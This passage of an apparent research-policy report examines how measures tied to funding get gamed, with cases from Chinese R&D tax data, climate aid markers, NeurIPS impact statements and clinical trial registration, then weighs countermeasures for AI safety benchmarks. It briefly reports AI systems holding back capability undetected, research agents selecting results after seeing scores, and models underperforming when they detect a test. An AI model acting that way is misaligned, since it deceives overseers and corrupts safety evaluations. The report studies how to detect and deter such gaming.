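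Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results. The paper covered the reasoning, the data and the training settings, and the system stored a copy that the agent could not change. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. Any change to the code required a new approval. An agent could still try many methods, but it couldn't test one and then describe it as something else. Human researchers can also register their plans in advance, but few would register 150 plans in two days.

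Repeating the work is also cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than a researcher's pay for seven hours. The $960 doesn't include the cost of the computers that trained the models.

Many checks on a capabilities correlation don't require any new training. A reviewer can test whether the published figure is unusually low by running the same short program that an author could use to search for the most flattering panel. The reviewer needs the saved scores of every model the team tested, including those left out of the paper.

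Complete records don't help if nobody can recognise the fault in them. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning usually didn't show that the model was holding back. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The paper attributes this to tasks that lack a clear standard of success and are hard to supervise. Judging how much a result will speed up the rest of the field is such a task, because an experiment's logs don't record what other developers later do with the result.

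People can also choose which records to submit. A researcher who runs an automated pipeline five times can submit a complete, accurate log of only the run with the lowest correlation. An auditor would not notice the missing runs unless someone outside the team had counted them.

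## What happened when other fields tied money or publication to a measure

No study has followed AI safety researchers before and after a funder or journal imposed a capability criterion. Researchers in other fields have measured what people did when a tax cut, public approval or publication began to depend on what they reported about their own work. None of these cases closely matches AI safety research, and in most of them other things changed at the same time as the rule.

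### Chinese firms that reported more research

China's InnoCom programme lowers the profit tax rate to 15% for firms that spend a large enough share of their sales revenue on research and development (R&D). Until 2008 the required share was 5% for every firm, and Chinese-owned firms outside the programme paid 33%. A reform that year cut the ordinary rate to 25% and set the required share at 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large ones. Firms just below the required share could gain a lot by reaching it. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and R&D spending of 2.9% of sales would save 3 million yuan in tax by spending another 0.3 million on R&D.

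*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined about 1.2 million annual tax records from manufacturers. In 2011, firms clustered at the R&D threshold for the tax cut in their own size group, not at those for the other two groups. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks until 2008, showed no clear cluster before the reform and an obvious one at 3% afterwards. The tax cut almost certainly caused the clustering.

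To check whether the extra research was real, the economists looked at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese firms record R&D as part of administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel, so a firm that relabels a travel bill as research reports more R&D and lower other administrative expenses. Those other expenses dropped sharply at each threshold, by 0.8% of sales for large firms, 1.3% for medium-sized firms and 1.4% for small ones. For a large firm, the drop equals about a quarter of the R&D it needs to qualify.

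Firms chose whether to apply to the programme, so the drop alone doesn't measure its effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore fitted a model of firms' decisions to the data for large firms. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D on average, from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Real research also grew, by 16.4% at the median firm that took part. Firms with poor research opportunities relabelled more.

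Part of the drop in other expenses may have been legitimate, because the tax cut could have led firms to record research they had previously overlooked or to move money from administration into research. When the economists assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their main estimates hardly changed.

One of their simulations complicates the theoretical case against pass marks. Where firms can easily relabel other expenses as R&D, a threshold may produce more real research than a credit on every yuan of R&D for the same loss of tax revenue, because the authorities can concentrate their audits on the few firms that apply. Chinese tax officials also hold invoices from a firm's business partners, so the firm can't easily invent an expense. A research funder has no comparable record of the model panels and scoring rules that a benchmark designer tried.

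### Aid projects with a climate label

In 1998, the Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor countries within the OECD, introduced a label for climate-related aid. Donors attach this "Rio marker" to their own projects that aim to reduce greenhouse gases or remove them from the air. An aid agency can use the marker to show voters that it is doing something about climate change, though donors receive no payment for it.

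Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, compared the markers with the projects' descriptions. They searched 636,962 projects from 21 donor countries for climate-related keywords, read the tens of thousands that matched, and looked again at every marked project that their search had missed. Donors had marked 10,414 projects:

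| What the description shows | Marked projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A link to climate change | 4,321 | 41% |
| Too little to judge | 2,867 | 28% |
| No link to climate change | 3,226 | 31% |

The unrelated projects included a Belgian film festival about love and an American project on the calls of savannah elephants. Belgium also marked a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but this looks more like a mistake than an attempt to deceive.

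The count was generous to donors because it accepted projects that help people adapt to a changing climate, which the official definition excluded. Only 2,798 of the marked projects, or 27%, would help reduce greenhouse gases. But donors also did not mark 3,254 projects that would help reduce them. A government that only wanted to inflate its figures would have had no reason to overlook so many, so carelessness and confusion must explain a good part of the errors.

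Politics explains some of the rest. For each additional percentage point of parliamentary seats that Green parties held, donors marked about 0.1 percentage points more of their projects, whatever the projects contained. That is about a sixteenth of the total, since only 1.6% of all projects had a marker, though Michaelowa and Michaelowa call their political effects relatively small. The estimate fell just short of statistical significance in two of their six analyses. Countries with more effective civil services mislabelled less, and so did left-wing governments, perhaps because they cared more about the policy itself.

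Later checks found the same problem. Germanwatch, an environmental organisation, examined a newer marker for adaptation projects and listed rushed coding, unclear definitions and political motives as possible causes. The Center for Global Development (2020), a think tank, argued that much of the recent growth in aid marked as reducing emissions came from relabelling rather than new activities.

A Rio marker is a yes-or-no judgement that donors make about their own projects. It is therefore more like a grant applicant's promise of "low capability externalities" than a capabilities correlation, which other researchers can recompute if the scores are public.

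### Impact statements at an AI conference

The case closest in subject comes from AI research. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. Reviewers checked whether the section addressed this adequately, but the conference did not reject papers solely because of it.

Enforcement affected few papers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent ethics advisers 13 papers that reviewers had rated strong technically but flagged for ethical concerns. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. It published 1,898 papers that year.

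*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) is a thematic analysis of a sample of 300 statements. The statements differed in how specific they were, how certain their authors sounded and whether those authors expected good or bad effects. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, but also about efficiency and robustness, which are ordinary selling points of a technical paper. The official guidance was thin, so an author could meet the requirement by repeating the case for the method.

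*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements and compares their themes and tone across subject areas, countries and types of employer. Both studies describe what authors wrote, but they can't show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, because every author at the conference faced the same rule.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors indicate, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. A ticked box is easier to count than a paragraph, but it contains less information about what authors expect to happen.

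This case involves the same kind of researchers that a capability criterion would, but their incentive was different. Authors gained nothing by writing a thoughtful statement, so the statements show how people comply with a weak requirement, not how they respond to a reward.

### Registering clinical trials in advance

To prevent selective reporting, medical researchers are supposed to name one or two primary outcomes before a clinical trial starts. A trial usually records many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers choose the primary ones afterwards, a useless drug may look effective by luck, just as a benchmark may look less correlated with capabilities than it is if its designers try several sets of models and publish the lowest correlation.

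To register a trial, researchers enter its design and outcomes in a public database that records the date of entry. A 1997 American law led to the largest such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. By 2005 leading medical journals would publish only registered trials.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

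Because none of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say it doesn't support a causal conclusion. They could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo. Other explanations remain possible, because ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

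Later trials may also have been less likely to find a benefit because their main outcomes were harder to improve, but the gap remains when only trials with such outcomes are counted. About half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can change without saving anyone's life. Among the trials in the paper's tables whose main outcome was death or a medical event such as a stroke, seven of 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later trials, by a rough count.

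The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to pick which outcome to emphasize, about half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. This shows that the researchers had the opportunity to pick a different outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone before 2000 did so.

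A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review, found that 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome.

Capability measurements are easier to repeat than heart trials. A large trial follows thousands of patients for years, so its researchers get one set of results. A benchmark designer can compute a capabilities correlation, change the benchmark and compute it again the same day.

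### Registered outcomes that changed anyway

Registration restricts researchers only if somebody compares the published paper with the original plan. The COMPare project did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines that requires researchers to report every outcome they planned to measure and to declare any changes. Researchers may change outcomes for good reasons, so the project counted only undeclared changes.

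*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, and both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome. That explanation fits poorly with the number of new outcomes the same papers reported. The *New England Journal* also denied that it had ever required authors to comply with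 CONSORT.

The 87% figure measures how often papers departed from their plans, not how often the departures made the results look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that comes closer to measuring the latter. In the typical study it covered, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of its 27 studies also examined the effect on statistical significance, and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration had reduced switching, but it does show that switching remained common among registered trials in prominent journals.

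COMPare worked because the trials had a dated plan. Nobody could run the same check on most safety benchmarks, because their designers seldom publish a plan before they compute a correlation.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

A registered report goes further than registration because the journal decides whether to accept a paper before anyone collects data. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis for review. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan. They may add other analyses if they label them as unplanned. The current format began at psychology and neuroscience journals in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide.

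Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The promise of publication is only one possible reason for the gap. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, or to repeat an experiment whose result they doubt. Those who choose it may also be more careful in general. The ordinary papers came from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis" and may not be typical.

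Poor research is a less likely explanation for the negative results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They gave the registered reports much higher marks for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

Most scientists believe that the abilities studied in parapsychology, such as telepathy, don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests for these abilities should be significant by luck. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published an early form of registered report from 1976 to 1992. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 of the journal's papers, found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in the registered reports, which is within the margin of error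 of 5%. Differences in topic or date did not explain the gap.

*Study preregistration*, a second study of the field, examined researchers who had registered their plans but had no promise of publication. The data supported 16% of 100 registered hypotheses and 46.6% of 204 unregistered ones. Even 16% is about three times what chance would produce. Fifteen of the 53 registered studies that set out to test a hypothesis had posted no results.

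Registration without early review may achieve less in ordinary psychology. A comparison of 193 registered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics found no clear difference in the share of positive results, although the registered studies had larger samples. Earlier comparisons that found a difference had counted registered reports among the registered studies. Early review, the promise to publish and the kind of researcher who accepts both could each explain why registered reports differ from studies that were only registered.

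Psychologists had a reason to look for effects because positive results were easier to publish, and registered reports address that bias. A safety researcher who wants to show a low capability externality has the opposite incentive, to find no effect. A journal's promise to publish either result would remove both incentives, but the figures from psychology measure only the bias toward positive results.

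### How much of the change was real

The Chinese tax records come closest to dividing a response into real and relabelled parts. Suppose a firm reports R&D of 100 after joining the programme. At the average rate of relabelling, 75.8 of this is real. If real R&D grew by 16.4%, it was 75.8/1.164 ≈ 65.1 before the firm joined. Reported R&D therefore rose by 34.9, of which 10.7 was real and 24.2 was relabelled. Real R&D made up about three quarters of the reported total but less than a third of the increase. The calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median and assumes that the firm relabelled nothing before it joined.

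The climate markers allow only the first kind of estimate, because nobody measured climate aid in the same way before donors began marking it. Among the marked projects with enough description to judge, 43% had no link to climate change. That is a higher share than in China. Firms there faced audits and the aid donors did not, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to audits, and much of the mislabelling was probably accidental.

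The studies of trials and psychology papers measure how often researchers reported success, so they can't show how much of a change in behaviour was real and how much was relabelling. If the rules explained all of each difference, selection would account for 86% of the successes in the earlier heart trials and 54% of those in ordinary psychology papers. The true shares are probably lower, because the main alternative explanations would also have reduced the number of successes.

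In China, where the evidence is best, the reward produced both real work and relabelling, often within the same firm. So when a rewarded measure rises, the real improvement may be much smaller than the reported one. The size of this gap in one field is a poor guide to its size in another, because it depends on how easily people can relabel their work and whether anyone checks.

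## How to make the measures harder to game

Every trick for lowering a capabilities correlation, or for hiding a capability gain, has at least one countermeasure. Each countermeasure takes time or money, and most create a new way to game the measure. The table lists the main trick that each countermeasure blocks and how far anyone has tried it. None of the trials involved researchers who stood to win money by defeating the countermeasure.

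| Remedy | Main trick it blocks | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model panel chosen by an outsider | Picking flattering models | Larger random panels, on capability benchmarks |
| Secret or future models | Tuning questions to the panel | One study with future models |
| Minimum reliability | Adding noise | Measured on safety benchmarks, but not as an entry rule |
| Judging size, not sign | Reversing a capability test | Part of the relabelling test |
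| Relabelling test | Giving a capability test a safety label | Three safety benchmarks |
| Response to a known safety improvement | Noise and statistical adjustment | The honesty benchmark MASK |
| Hidden capability tests | Choosing tests that miss a gain | Proposal only |
| Analysis stated in advance | Changing the analysis after seeing results | At least one study of AI models |
| Full range of analyses | Reporting the best of several | Partly, in one audit of safety benchmarks |
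| Logs of all runs | Leaving out bad runs | Papers written by AI research systems |
| Random audits | Anything that leaves a trace | Simulation, and one funder of laboratory science |
| Later review of use | Understating how much a result speeds up the field | Proposal only |

### A panel the designer does not choose

If someone else picks the models, a benchmark's designer can't search for a set that makes the benchmark look good. The set should include weak and strong models from many developers, because a narrow range of ability by itself lowers the correlation between benchmark scores and general capability.

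Perlitz and colleagues tested part of this remedy on capability benchmarks. When they chose the models and the reference benchmark arbitrarily, the agreement between two benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 0.31. Using at least ten randomly chosen models reduced this to 0.20. Adding two more rules, one for the statistic and one for the reference score, reduced it to 0.10. The rule for the reference score is to average several benchmarks instead of relying on one, which the capabilities score already does.

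A fixed panel still lets designers tune their benchmark to it by keeping the questions that happen to give a low correlation. Keeping some of the panel's models secret would prevent this, if designers submit the finished benchmark and somebody else runs it. The secret models would have to be ones that designers can't test themselves, such as unreleased or privately modified models. If they were only an undisclosed selection of public models, a designer could tune the benchmark on every public model and do well on the secret ones too. Each result also reveals a little about the secret models, so the organisation running the panel would have to limit how often a team can submit.

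Models that don't exist yet are the hardest to tune for, so a measure is harder to game if its method is registered before the test models are released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applied this approach to a related problem, in which researchers try several language models and settings until one gives the result they want. The study first tested 14 models from four developers. On 25 March 2026 it registered its full method and the rules for which later models would count, and then ran the registered analysis on six models released after that date.

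The drawback for a capabilities correlation is that a funder would need several years of model releases to learn much, since a correlation of 0.25 across six models has a 95% interval from about −0.72 to 0.89. A handful of new models could still expose a badly overfitted benchmark if the capable ones all scored much higher than expected from the published correlation.

The panel also needs regular updates. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, scores on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA followed scale less closely among earlier, weaker models than among later ones. A benchmark could therefore pass with an old panel but fail with a new one. Age doesn't always matter this much. When Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released afterwards, their main findings held in both groups.

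### Checks on the benchmark itself

Requiring a minimum reliability for a safety benchmark blocks the easiest way to lower its measured correlation with capabilities, which is to add noise. If the benchmark's reliability is at least 0.90 and the capabilities score has no noise, a measured correlation of 0.40 means the true correlation is at most about 0.42. At a reliability of 0.25, the true correlation would be 0.80.

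*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows that good safety benchmarks can meet such a standard. The audit repeatedly split each benchmark's questions into two random halves, compared the models' scores on them, and corrected for each half being shorter than the full test. The resulting reliability was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Specificity on R-Judge had a reliability of 0.99, so a noisy set of questions can't explain its correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. A test of blackmail and leaking, which had only two scenarios to compare, reached 0.70. By the standard formula, it would need about four times as much testing to reach 0.90.

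Designers could game a reliability rule by padding the benchmark with near-copies of the same questions. If each question appears ten times in slightly different words, chance successes and failures on it will affect both halves of the benchmark alike, and the two scores will agree almost perfectly. Splitting the questions also misses variation between runs, because both halves come from the same run. A funder would have to put similar questions in the same half and run the whole benchmark more than once.

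Anyone checking a benchmark's reliability should also check how widely models' scores on it vary. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the gap between the best and median models, after rescaling, was below 0.05. In the forum discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader suggested reporting this variation next to the correlation, since nobody can advertise a big advance on a benchmark where all models score about the same. One of the paper's researchers largely agreed, but added that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

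#### Size instead of sign

A funder can block reversed capability tests by ignoring the sign of the correlation, so that −0.85 counts as being as close to capability as 0.85. In DecodingTrust-Fair, for example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and is penalised if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that the benchmark's rankings correlate negatively with those of knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than with those of other bias benchmarks. They suggest that a model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger gaps between groups. If the sign were kept, this benchmark would count as decorrelated because its negative correlation falls below the 40% line.

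The rule would also exclude some benchmarks that safety researchers want. Of those Ren and colleagues measured, it would exclude the sycophancy test (−66.8%), MACHIAVELLI (−49.9%) and one of the three jailbreak tests (−42.8%). A problem that gets worse as models improve may be the one that most needs work, so a strong negative correlation is a better reason to ask what the benchmark measures than to reject it.

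A designer could get around the size rule by combining a part that has a positive correlation with a part that has a negative one. Requiring a separate correlation for every part prevents this only if the funder can see the parts, so the funder also needs the score for each question.

#### The relabelling test

Desai and colleagues' relabelling test checks whether a benchmark has more in common with another concept than with its own label. It can expose a reasoning test presented as a bias test. The full study took about 1,050 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but the team released its data, so the next designer needs to run only the new benchmark. At the study's average over 56 benchmarks, that would take about 19 hours.

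A noisy benchmark can pass the test. Random scores for 53 models would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11 with any other benchmark. The relabelling statistic would be close to zero, which gives no reason to change the label. To catch such a benchmark, a funder would have to require a clearly negative value, like the one for the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench. That rule would also reject some good benchmarks, because safety benchmarks with the same label often correlate only weakly with each other.

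A designer could also get around it through the answer format. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge tend to resemble one another, so adopting an AI judge could make a benchmark look more like the refusal benchmarks that already use one. Comparing the benchmark only with others in the same format would prevent this, but some concepts have too few such benchmarks. The funder should also choose the alternative labels, because Desai and colleagues tested only labels they already had reason to suspect, and a designer could pick ones unlikely to challenge their own.

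#### Response to a known safety improvement

A benchmark that measures safety should give a model a better score after its developers make it safer. The MASK Benchmark showed this by instructing and training models to be more honest. This check exposes benchmarks with random scores. It also exposes a benchmark whose correlation with capability is low only because capability was subtracted from the score, provided that the adjusted score no longer responds to safety.

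The check requires a method that everyone accepts as a safety improvement, and a newly described danger may not have one. Designers could also choose an improvement that suits their benchmark, such as training a model on questions very similar to the benchmark's. An outsider should therefore choose the method and also test a change that raises capability but not safety, which should not change the score.

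Where no accepted improvement exists, a measure's agreement with a different test of the same property is weaker but useful evidence. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, after adjusting for knowledge, though the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result supports interpreting AgentHarm scores as a measure of that compliance, not of safety in general.

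### Hidden tests of a safety technique

These checks on benchmarks don't show whether a safety technique makes a model more capable. To find out, a funder could give outside testers the model from before and after the technique was applied. The testers would run capability tests that the research team has never seen, so the team could no longer choose tests that are too easy or that leave out the affected skill.

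The testers would have to give both versions the same budget for trying prompts, adding tools and tuning the model. They would also need enough questions to rule out a gain of a size the funder set in advance, as in equivalence testing. This would be expensive, mostly because bringing out each model's full ability takes skilled work. A team with a large or confidential model may also be unable to hand it over.

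A team could game a capability test by submitting a version of its model trained for less time than the one it plans to release, or by leaving out a setting that raises capability. Testers can block this by choosing the version themselves from the team's saved files. A model that does worse when it detects a test is harder to deal with, and this could happen even if the researchers didn't intend it. Extra training on sample questions may restore the hidden ability, but testers can't be sure that it has restored all of it.

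Readers can't check the results if the questions are secret. The testers could publish each set of questions after retiring it, but they would then have to keep writing new ones.

### What a pass mark can establish

Even a perfectly honest correlation is too uncertain to support a precise pass mark. Take a measured correlation of 0.25 across 26 models, the number in Ren and colleagues' main analysis. The conversion used earlier for selective reporting turns 0.25 into *z* = 0.2554. For rank correlations, a common adjustment puts the standard deviation of *z* at

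√(1.06/(*n* − 3)) = √(1.06/23) ≈ 0.215

The 95% interval for *z* is 0.2554 ± 1.96 × 0.215, and converting its endpoints back to correlations gives roughly −0.16 to 0.59. The benchmark could be unrelated to capability, or its correlation could be well above the 40% line.

To put the upper end of the interval below 0.40, which corresponds to *z* = 0.4236, the panel would need

*n* = 3 + 1.06 × (1.96/(0.4236 − 0.2554))² ≈ 147 models

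This is slightly more than the 142 models in HELM, one of the largest collections of benchmark results. A benchmark that measured 0.10 would need only 42 models, but one that measured 0.35 would need about 1,200. These figures assume that the models are independent. Models from the same family tend to get similar scores, so the real requirements are higher.

The next table turns the calculation around. It gives the measured correlation at which the whole 95% interval lies on one side of 0.40.

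| Models in the panel | Clearly below 0.40 if the measured value is at most | Clearly above 0.40 if the measured value is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.16 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 53 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 147 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

With 26 models, a measured correlation between 0.00 and 0.69 is too uncertain to place above or below the 0.40 threshold. If a funder also ignores the sign, only a benchmark with a measured correlation of almost exactly zero has a confidence interval that fits between −0.40 and 0.40. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.285 for CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, but the true value could be as high as 0.61. Their results for the conversation test MT-Bench (0.787) and the science questions in GPQA (0.777) are clearly above the threshold.

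Researchers often use even smaller panels. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares evaluation methods across 15 models, chosen to span a wide range of ability. It gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero, and treats this as precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a funder would need far more precision to tell a correlation of 0.30 from one of 0.45.

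Passing every benchmark with a measured correlation below 0.40 would produce many errors even if nobody gamed the measure. With 26 models, a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.55 would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a true correlation of 0.25 would fail about 22% of the time. Requiring the whole confidence interval to be below 0.40 would prevent most undeserved passes, but it would also reject nearly every honest benchmark.

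The measure is better at identifying benchmarks that clearly follow capability than at certifying benchmarks that don't. A funder could therefore ask for an explanation when the whole interval is above the line, and otherwise base no decision on the number. Designers would then gain little by moving a result from 0.43 to 0.39.

Perlitz and colleagues also object to fixed thresholds, because the same correlation can be high for one set of models and low for another. They propose comparing a benchmark with the typical agreement among established benchmarks, and treating it as different if it falls more than one standard deviation below the average. Ren and colleagues' figures for pairs of capability benchmarks would put the cutoff at 67.5 − 14.3 = 53.2%, which is more lenient than 40%. A cutoff based on how closely each capability benchmark follows the overall capabilities score would probably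 be higher still. A moving cutoff is harder to target, but whoever selects the established benchmarks can shift it, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small panel.

### Stating the analysis in advance

A designer who publishes a dated plan can't quietly switch models, scoring rules or capability tests after seeing the correlation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI research needs such plans even more than research on people does, because there are far more possible combinations of model, prompt and settings, and trying another one takes almost no effort.

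*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether designers published a plan before they built the evaluation. The plan should state what the evaluation will measure, what claims it is meant to support, and how the designers will select or exclude tasks. This would be new for many safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 they reviewed explicitly specify the risks they cover.

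The rule is also easy to evade because models are easy to run. A designer can compute the correlation privately, find a flattering analysis and then register it as a plan, or register several plans and publish only one. Medical trials are much harder to repeat, yet many still departed from their registered outcomes. Tests on future models prevent this, because no one can run them beforehand.

Predictions also need a timestamp from somebody else. *Safety, or Just Capability?* set out its hypotheses and rules before each stage, but no outside service recorded when, so it describes all its analyses as exploratory. It also predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding misbehaviour would lie between −0.20 and 0.25 after more models were added, and the result was −0.16. An independent timestamp would have made that result better evidence.

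### Reporting every reasonable analysis

When several analyses are defensible, a team can report all of them, which removes the advantage of picking one. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) examines how many such choices researchers have when comparing statistical methods on a collection of datasets. It suggests that researchers may often make these choices after seeing the results, and points out that readers have no way to check.

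A full report of a capabilities correlation would give results for each reasonable scoring rule, capability test and set of models. The scores already exist, so this would take little extra computing. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did part of this by reporting results under several scoring rules and recalculating them with each developer's models left out in turn. Perlitz and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement between benchmarks separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 models of similar rank, since two benchmarks may give the same models low scores but rank the best ones differently.

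The drawback is that readers get a range instead of a number. For R-Judge, the range was 0.07 to 0.76, which is not enough by itself for a funder to make a decision. Designers could also fill the list with noisy analyses that pull the middle of the range down. The funder can prevent this by deciding beforehand which analyses go on the list and which figure counts. The highest correlation would be the hardest figure to game, but one bad scoring rule on the list would then count against a good benchmark.

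### Keeping logs of every run

Logs can show what a paper leaves out, such as 20 panels that gave a high correlation before the reported panel gave a low one. In the test by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor given only the finished paper detected 32% of the cases in which an AI research system had picked its result after seeing the test scores. With the logs and code, it detected 67% and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound papers, about the same share as without them.

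False accusations matter more when gaming is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers hide this kind of selection. The auditor would flag 67 of them and 243 of the 900 sound papers, so only about 22% of its flags would be correct. A funder could use the auditor to decide which papers a person should read, but not to impose penalties. The auditor ran on a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better.

Storing logs is easy compared with reading them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, propose a step-by-step method with example code, but say that the field still lacks a standard approach. Without one, two auditors could read the same logs and reach different conclusions.

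A team can hide a run by doing it on another computer. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail against deliberate misuse that never appears in the logs. A funder could require teams to run all their tests through an outside service that counts them, as the keeper of a secret panel would do anyway. That would cover tests on the secret panel, but teams could still practice privately on public models.

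### The arithmetic of random audits

A funder that can't investigate every project in depth can still make cheating too risky to be worthwhile by investigating a few at random. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study in biomedicine, starts from the problem that any laboratory can claim to follow good practice, but others can rely on that claim only if someone can verify it.

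Let *G* be a researcher's gain from gaming, *p* the chance of an audit, and *P* the penalty on top of losing the gain. If an audit always finds the gaming, it pays on average

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*

The expected net gain from gaming a measure is zero or less when the penalty *P* is at least *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *G* is the gain if the project isn't audited and *p* is the chance of an audit. If the funder audits one project in ten, the penalty must be at least 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the gain.

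| Share of projects audited | Smallest penalty that removes the profit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 49 times the gain |
| 1 in 10 | 9 times the gain |
| 1 in 4 | 3 times the gain |
| 1 in 2 | Equal to the gain |

Penalties must be larger when audits are imperfect. If auditors catch 67% of the gaming they examine, as Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did for selected results, a 10% audit rate gives a 6.7% chance of being caught, and the penalty must be about 14 times the gain. If auditors also wrongly accuse 27% of the honest researchers they examine, gaming raises the risk of a penalty by only 4 percentage points. The penalty must then be about 23 times the gain, and many of the people penalized will be innocent.

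Funders have few ways to impose a penalty of that size. Taking back the grant only removes the gain, and by then the team has usually spent much of the money on salaries and computing. A research funder normally cannot levy fines, and no university would sign a contract that made it liable for nine times the grant. The most a funder can withhold is future money, so it would have to rely on excluding researchers from later grants.

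Suppose gaming raises the chance of winning an $800,000 grant by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of $160,000. A penalty of nine times that gain is $1.44 million. A researcher who wins a third of applications for such grants loses about $267,000 on average for each competition missed, so the exclusion has to cover five or six competitions to impose that penalty. If gaming turns a certain rejection into a certain award, the exclusion has to cover 27 competitions, which is most of a career.

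Exclusion from future funding does little to deter people who don't expect to apply again, such as doctoral students about to join a company. It is also weaker if other funders don't honour it. A shared blacklist would fix that but would make a false accusation far more damaging, so researchers would need a fair way to appeal.

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulates 100 laboratories that compete to publish. In the simulation, careless laboratories publish more, and productive ones are more likely to produce successors that copy their habits. Without audits, nearly all runs ended with the highest possible rate of false findings. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of runs.

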